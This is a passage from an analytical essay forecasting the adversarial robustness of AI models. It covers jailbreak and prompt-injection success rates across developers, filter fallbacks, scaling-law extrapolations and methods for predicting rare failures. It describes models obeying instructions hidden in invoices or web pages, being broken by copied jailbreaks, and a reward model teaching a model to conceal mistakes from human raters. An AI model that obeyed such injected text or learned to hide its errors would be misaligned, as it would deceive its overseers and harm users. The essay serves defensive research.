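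Anthropic now uses one classifier to inspect what an agent reads and another to block dangerous actions, and argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. Using both should help against attackers who can't adapt, but FAR.AI's 71% result suggests that multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate how often attackers who can adapt will succeed.

A filter meant to prevent misuse can also expose an agent to a different kind of attack by handing its work to a weaker model. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5, its filters passed certain requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. But Opus 4.8 was about twice as vulnerable to prompt injection as Fable 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The technology blogger paddo points out in *The Cage Is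 in the Table Now* (2026) that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

The filters also hinder ordinary users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but paddo notes that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity filters interrupted unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the company kept the same arrangement in November, selling one model under two names, with stronger filters on the version open to everyone.

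### Capability and robustness across developers

The leading models of different companies differ in how hard they are to attack, though they should be about equally hard if capability determined robustness. In the Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 63% of the time after 100 attempts, while The Decoder reports rates of up to 92% for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

The spread was much wider on FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, where attackers could break Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. OpenAI's model did about as well as Anthropic's, so strong protection isn't specific to one company's methods.

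DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst of all. FAR.AI's *News* page reports that in May 2026 attackers with little skill got past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. Because the attackers didn't have to find a jailbreak themselves, they succeeded where the capability-gap formula would have predicted that weak attackers fail against such a capable model. Protection against copied attacks depends on whether the developer fixes known weaknesses, and DeepSeek had not fixed this one.

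Some capable models comply with harmful requests even without an attack. When FAR.AI asked recent models to persuade people of extreme views, such as support for terrorism, Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request, while GPT and Claude models almost never complied, according to the same *News* page.

These results are compatible with those of Panfilov and colleagues, who fitted a separate curve to each target because their targets also differed widely in safety training. More capable targets were generally harder to trick, but the better protected Llama 3 family was tricked less often at the same capability gap. Among the leading models of 2026, differences in safety training and filters seem to matter more than the remaining differences in ability. The rankings don't separate the effects of training and filters, because FAR.AI attacked some models with their filters on. Without its filters,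 Fable 5 might be much closer to its competitors.

Developers with weak safeguards could probably catch up without a research breakthrough. FAR.AI published a minimum standard alongside its leaderboard, consisting entirely of defences already in other developers' products. Models with public weights would lose much of that protection, because anyone who runs their own copy can leave out the filters, and the developer can't count their attempts.

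## Predicting the robustness of superhuman systems if current methods continue

FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates what it costs to break a finished model. A harder question, from the 2023 agenda, is how vulnerable superhuman systems will be if developers keep using today's methods. Nobody can attack these systems yet, so any prediction depends on trends in capability, defence and attack, and on how long those trends will last.

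### Steps of a forecast

1. Fix the threat model and decide what counts as robust enough.
2. State what the status quo scenario holds constant.
3. Extrapolate capability, which affects how much people will entrust to the system.
4. Extrapolate defence, by estimating how hard the system will be to break with today's attacks.
5. Extrapolate attack, by estimating how much better and cheaper attacks will become.
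6. Compare the results for the same date.

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices, and an attacker can submit forged ones with hidden instructions. Today a successful attack costs $100 and yields $1,000. Over five years, better training makes the agent ten times as expensive to break with any given method, but attack tools become five times as efficient, so a successful attack costs $200. If the company by then lets the agent pay invoices of up to $100,000, the attacker's return per dollar has risen from $10 to $500, even though the agent is harder to break.

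What counts as robust enough matters just as much. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* deliberately sets a low bar, requiring only that a system can't practically be exploited with catastrophic results. A system could meet this bar even if an attacker diverted most of its resources for a while, as long as the harm wasn't permanent and the attacker eventually ran out of exploits. In one example, stickers on road signs make a self-driving car circle the block instead of reaching its destination. The car fails on robust accuracy, the usual measure, but meets this definition because it doesn't crash.

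The definition leaves open whether "cannot be exploited" includes vulnerable systems that nobody dares to attack. If governments threaten retaliation, such a system may be safe for as long as the threat deters attackers. A forecast should treat this kind of safety separately from robustness, because deterrence can fail without any change in the system.

The forecast also depends on which methods count as current. In 2024, the status quo meant larger models, some safety training and no breakthrough. By 2026, leading companies had added filters, account monitoring and adjustable reasoning, which FAR.AI's scaling experiments did not measure. A forecast based only on those experiments therefore leaves out much of the protection that commercial products now have.

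### Three possible trends

The agenda proposed comparing the slopes of two scaling laws, one for capability and one for robustness. The gap between capability and robustness widens if robustness improves more slowly, stays the same if both improve at the same rate, and closes if robustness improves faster.

Suppose a model gets 8% of ordinary inputs and 40% of adversarial inputs wrong. Each error rate falls as a power of the model's size, with its own exponent b. Each tenfold increase in size halves the error on ordinary inputs (b ≈ 0.30). The last three columns show the error on adversarial inputs for different values of b.

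| Model size | Clean error | Slower (b ≈ 0.10) | Same rate (b ≈ 0.30) | Faster (b ≈ 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 8% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 times | 4% | 32% | 20% | 16% |
| 100 times | 2% | 25.6% | 10% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 times | 1% | 20.5% | 5% | 2.6% |

Whether the gap widens depends on how the forecaster measures it:

| Measure of the gap | At the start | Slower, at 1,000 times the size | Same rate | Faster |
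|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error under attack minus clean error | 32 points | 19.5 points | 4 points | 1.6 points |
| Error under attack divided by clean error | 5 | 20.5 | 5 | 2.6 |

The ratio behaves as the agenda describes, but the difference shrinks in all three cases. The difference is the number of extra failures per 100 inputs under attack. The ratio measures how much the ordinary error rate understates the error rate under attack. In the slower case, users who see a 1% error rate may trust a system that fails a fifth of the time under attack.

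Neither measure gives the total harm, which also depends on the number of attacks. If larger models do more work and are more attractive targets, the number of attacks may grow tenfold with each tenfold increase in size. After three such increases, 100 attacks would become 100,000, and the number of successful attacks would rise from 40 to about 20,500, 5,000 or 2,600, depending on the trend.

The power law also assumes that errors can fall to zero, but the formula fitted to CIFAR-10 has a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy even with perfect data. If clean errors kept shrinking while errors under attack levelled off at 10%, the ratio of errors under attack to clean errors would grow without limit, however fast robustness had improved at first.

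Early forecasts underestimated progress in capability and overestimated progress in robustness. In August 2021, professional forecasters in a prize contest predicted the best results AI would achieve by June 2022. They expected 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the best result was 50.3%. They expected 70.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the best network reached 66.6%. Robust accuracy was the only one of the contest's four benchmarks to improve more slowly than predicted, and no network passed 70.4% until 2023.

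### The probabilities given in 2023

The agenda gave subjective probabilities for when someone would solve robustness relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society.

| When someone solves robustness | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

These figures imply an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive while AI systems are still exploitable. An earlier solution could come from an unexpected algorithmic insight, or from robustness improving steadily as systems became more capable. Pretraining on large datasets, for instance, had already made image classifiers more robust. But the field had made only limited progress in almost a decade, so Gleave thought a solution within the next decade was unlikely.

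The estimate for a later solution is 45% because the problem would attract much more effort. Once a large share of the world economy depended on vulnerable AI, robustness research might receive as much money as all of information security, or even as much as a country spends on defence. AI systems could also do part of the research, which would make it cheaper. Attackers would benefit too, but some defences might be hard to find and, once found, almost impossible to break.

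Cryptography developed this way. Codebreakers kept pace with code makers for decades, and in the Second World War each side read many of the other's messages. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, lasted until 1999, when its short keys made it breakable. Its successor, AES, dates from 2001, and experts still consider it secure in practice.

The comparison with cryptography is less encouraging than it first appears, because cryptographers have advantages that defenders of neural networks lack. Adding one bit to a cipher's key takes the user almost no extra compute and doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. In FAR.AI's spam experiments, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed. Cryptographers also have an exact definition of success and a secret key that the attacker lacks. An AI model has to match human judgement on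 any input, and nobody can write that judgement down completely. *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (Carlini, 2022) contrasts the cipher AES with defences for neural networks, which researchers keep breaking.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move to language models has made robustness research harder. Progress was slow even on simple problems such as small changes to images, where researchers agreed on the rules. With language models, they often disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, so they may not recognise a solution if they find one.

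The 35% for "never" assumes that better machine learning keeps helping both attackers and defenders. Systems in 2040 would then resist attacks from 2020 but not from 2039. Perfect robustness is possible in simple settings such as noughts and crosses, where a program can check every continuation. Gleave also thought it possible to limit how much an opponent could exploit a poker program, but expected open-ended tasks to be much harder.

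If nobody ever solves robustness, states might deter attacks on their AI systems by threatening retaliation, as they do to deter nuclear attacks. The agenda calls this unstable, because cyberattacks are often hard to attribute and many more groups can launch them than can launch nuclear attacks. Developers might instead agree not to attack one another, or one system might gain a large enough lead to protect itself, which would concentrate power dangerously.

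### The forecast in late 2026

Nobody has solved robustness by the agenda's definition. Two of the four products on FAR.AI's leaderboard withstood its attacks, but breaking each of the other two cost less than $300. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon can choose the weakest capable model, so one well-protected product does little to prevent a catastrophe while others are easy to break.

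The agenda also claimed that no machine learning system solving a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't refute this, because a test costs about $14,000, far less than a government could spend. They do suggest that attacks now require more resources. Software security improved in the same way. Most operating systems probably still contain serious flaws, but most attackers can't find one.

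Prompt injection became much less effective against Anthropic's models during 2026, but without filters, the models' refusals of harmful requests showed no clear improvement. No comparable measurements exist for reward models under pressure from training, which are the agenda's main concern. The evidence therefore justifies more optimism than in 2023 about misuse of closely monitored chatbots, but little change to the forecast for models that help train other models.

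Other forecasts vary widely. *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* (2019), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers attackers who may submit any image, not just a slightly altered one. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* had set the goal of making no confident errors against such an attacker. In October 2025, 79 forecasters estimated a date of 6 October 2026. That date has passed, and the best CIFAR-10 classifier known in July still failed on about a quarter of images when attackers could make only small changes, which are much easier to defend against.

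This forecast was probably out of date. In December 2024, Metaculus still showed a 25% chance of a solution by 29 July 2024, even though that date had passed without one. Many participants had apparently not updated their predictions.

A play-money market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, uses a more practical standard. A model passes if it has been public for a while, no research paper shows how to break it, and people generally agree that it is hard to break, as they do about Linux or Chrome. The market gave a 51% chance of such a model by January 2027 and 83% by January 2030. Very few people traded in it, and the 2027 figure looks far too high given how easily attackers broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model, in May 2026.

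Individual forecasts also tend to be too confident. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI. On one question, at most half of the answers could be right, because people had given narrow ranges that didn't overlap (Carlini, 2025). The agenda's 20%, 45% and 35% are useful as a statement of belief, but the differences between them are not precise.

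### Does general competence bring robustness?

The best argument that robustness will arrive by default is that most known failures look like incompetence. KataGo loses to a trap that an amateur would see. An assistant that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page has mistaken the page's text for a request from its user. A system that understood its task fully would make neither mistake, and developers have strong commercial reasons to build one. Consistent with this argument, Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injection far better than earlier models, even without added safeguards.

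The agenda took the argument seriously and concluded that if current systems only imitate intelligence, transformative AI may be decades away, and many of these failures may disappear before it arrives. But AI has become far more capable since 2023 while remaining exploitable, so its vulnerability is now weaker evidence for long timelines.

The argument also risks being circular. If "full understanding" means that no input can fool the system, robustness follows by definition. Competence is useful for forecasting only if developers can measure it without attacking the system, for example by exam scores or playing strength. KataGo was already superhuman by that standard while the trap still worked. Safety training also differs between models, so Opus 5 may have improved because it was trained against prompt injection and not because it is more capable.

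Failed attacks don't prove that a model is robust. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* points out that people have jailbroken language models in ways that no automated search had found. Researchers may not yet know how to test whether a language model is robust.

### Do attackers gain as much as defenders?

The opposite view is that robustness will always lag, because attackers can use the same progress as defenders. A simple version of this argument follows from Panfilov and colleagues' formula, which predicts a 31% attack success rate whenever attacker and target are equally capable. If attackers can always get a model about as capable as the target, making the target more capable will never be enough to protect it.

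Language models may also have a permanent weakness in how they process text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the user's text as data, so that the database never runs it as a command. A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, because it processes both as text to predict the next token. The NCSC concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

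OpenAI has similarly said that prompt injection, much like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, December 2025). In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the company reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deception. A forged message from a colleague may contain no suspicious instruction, so the agent has to judge whether the request is plausible.

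But a permanent weakness may do little harm in practice. People still fall for scams, yet banks keep most losses at a tolerable level. The 31% figure is also for an attacker who gets up to 25 attempts against a model with the average safety training of those in the study, and developers can change both conditions. The disagreement is over whether defenders have advantages that don't shrink as attackers improve, such as control over access and the ability to test a model before release.

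### Can people correct the errors during training?

Another objection is that models will remain exploitable but that this doesn't matter much for alignment. If people keep correcting the reward model during training, poor robustness just makes the reward model less sample-efficient, meaning that developers need more human judgements.

How many more corrections people need to make depends on how well the reward model generalises. Suppose it has a million errors that the main model could exploit. If each correction removes 1% of the remaining errors, about 1,400 corrections leave only one. If each correction fixes only the error that people noticed, they need almost a million. Larger models usually learn more from each example, as FAR.AI's classifiers did, which supports the more optimistic view. Companies already use RLHF successfully, and they have reason to notice and fix exploits early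 because a badly exploited reward model produces a bad chatbot.

Gleave replied that the past success of RLHF may not continue. Current training takes little feedback because it mostly brings out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. Teaching it to exceed human ability may take far more, and developers may not be able to collect human judgements fast enough. Adversarial training also corrects errors one batch at a time and still leaves many that can be exploited.

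Gleave was also concerned about what a model learns before the correction. For example, the reward model might briefly reward an answer that conceals a mistake. When people later penalise the concealment they noticed, training may remove the habit, in which case the only problem is the need for extra judgements. But training may instead teach the model to conceal mistakes better, and then more judgements may not help. An experiment could test this by briefly rewarding concealment, correcting it, and then looking for concealment that the people giving feedback could not see.

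OpenAI hopes to use a similar cycle of correction after release. According to Gizmodo, the company expects that responding rapidly to new prompt injections will keep reducing the real-world risk. This works when each incident is small, but it offers little protection against an attack whose first success causes permanent harm.

### Predicting rare failures from small samples

Some failures are so rare that a developer won't see them in a test with 1,000 prompts, but will see them among billions of real queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict them. The method estimates the probability p that a prompt causes a failure, called the elicitation probability, rather than just recording whether it does. If the model refuses a prompt 9,999 times out of 10,000, p is 0.0001, which is useful to know even if a single test shows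 only a refusal.

The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the prediction is

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. The researchers estimate them from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the most dangerous has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth most dangerous 10⁻⁶. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If this pattern continues, the results are:

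| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A system can also be risky even if each individual prompt is very unlikely to cause a failure. If 100,000 prompts each have a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then predicted the worst result in a large set from a much smaller one. Across all settings, 72% of predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000.

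The remaining predictions could be very wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of predictions were off by at most one order, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter most because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

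In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. It also worked for failures that involve no attacker, such as a model choosing a power-seeking action in a multiple-choice question after a developer gave it an unusual role.

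These forecasts cover up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, and assume the new prompts resemble the test prompts. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by studying each refusal and writing something different. The method is therefore better suited to prompts from ordinary users and from attackers who send many variations of one idea.

It also needs a finished model. To make predictions about future systems, researchers would have to measure how C and k change between model generations and extrapolate those changes, which Jones and colleagues did not attempt.

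### How far the trends can stretch

A small mistake in a scaling law's exponent matters more the further the law is extrapolated. If the error under attack falls with an exponent of 0.10, a millionfold increase in model size reduces it to a quarter. An exponent of 0.05 would reduce it only to a half, and 0.15 would reduce it to an eighth. FAR.AI's Pythia classifiers cover about a thousandfold range of sizes, and the CIFAR-10 networks behind the most detailed image formula cover only a sixtyfold range. Neither range is wide enough to determine the exponent that precisely for much larger systems.

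An accurate trend can become irrelevant when the threat model changes. For years, research on language models focused on attacks that use strings of odd tokens, but OpenAI now describes attacks that resemble ordinary deception. Someone who perfectly predicted resistance to odd strings would still have known little about resistance to deception. Training against one kind of attack can also leave a model vulnerable to another, so forecasters should track several threat models and focus most on the one where a system does worst.

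Automated research makes the forecast even more uncertain. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and they can search for both attacks and defences. A defender can search a model for weaknesses before release, with full access to its weights. Automation eventually favours the defender if the model has a limited number of serious weaknesses and each repair is permanent. But if each repair leaves similar weaknesses elsewhere, automation mostly gives attackers a steady supply of new methods. KataGo's history fits the second case better, since new loop attacks still worked after 17 months of targeted training.

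The agenda cites humans as evidence against the robustness of general intelligence, although others sometimes cite them as proof that a general intelligence can be robust. People evolved among others who tried to deceive them, yet some cult members have lost their possessions, freedom or lives to manipulation. There is also evidence that people react to some of the images that fool groups of vision models.

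People may seem more robust than they are because they are hard to attack. Nobody can make a million attempts on the same person, erase their memory after each one, or compute which change to a sentence would persuade them most. An attacker with a copy of an AI model can do all of this to the model. Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses, whereas a trick that works on one person often fails on another. So human-level competence would not make AI systems as safe from manipulation as people are, unless developers also limited what attackers could do.

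### Designs that tolerate exploitable components

The agenda's preferred alternative, fault-tolerant design, resembles the computer security principle of giving each program only the permissions it needs. Only a small trusted core then has to be perfectly secure, rather than the whole system.

The NCSC gives similar advice. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency wants developers to treat language models as "confusable deputies", assistants that an outsider can trick into misusing their authority, and to limit what a compromised output can do. For example, an email assistant that reads web pages might need the user's approval before writing to a new address.

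Such limits can reduce harm more than a large gain in robustness would. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts against an agent that pays invoices, and 1% succeed. If the agent can pay up to $10,000 at a time, the ten successes cost up to $100,000. Lowering the limit to $50 reduces the maximum loss to $500. To match that through robustness alone, the developer would have to cut the attack success rate to 0.005%. But the lower limit makes the agent less useful, and users who have to approve every payment may stop reading the requests. Payment limits also don't stop the model from giving out dangerous information, which nobody can take back.

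Separation is harder in training, because a reward model has to influence the main model. Developers can instead limit how strongly they optimize for high scores. One way is to sample N answers from a model trained to imitate people and keep the one the reward model scores highest. If the imitating model produces an exploit once in a million answers, the chance that it appears among 16 samples is at most 16 in a million. Ordinary reinforcement learning could make the same exploit steadily more common after it earned a high score. Sampling takes too much computation when N is large, so the agenda suggests training a model to produce the selected answers directly.

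Developers could also look for exploits by retraining the main model from an earlier saved version with a corrected reward model. A large difference between the original and retrained models would suggest that the original had exploited an error in the original reward model. The number of additional human judgements this required would measure how much extra work poor robustness creates in practice. The method still depends on people recognising bad answers, and it can't reveal an error that the original and corrected reward models share.
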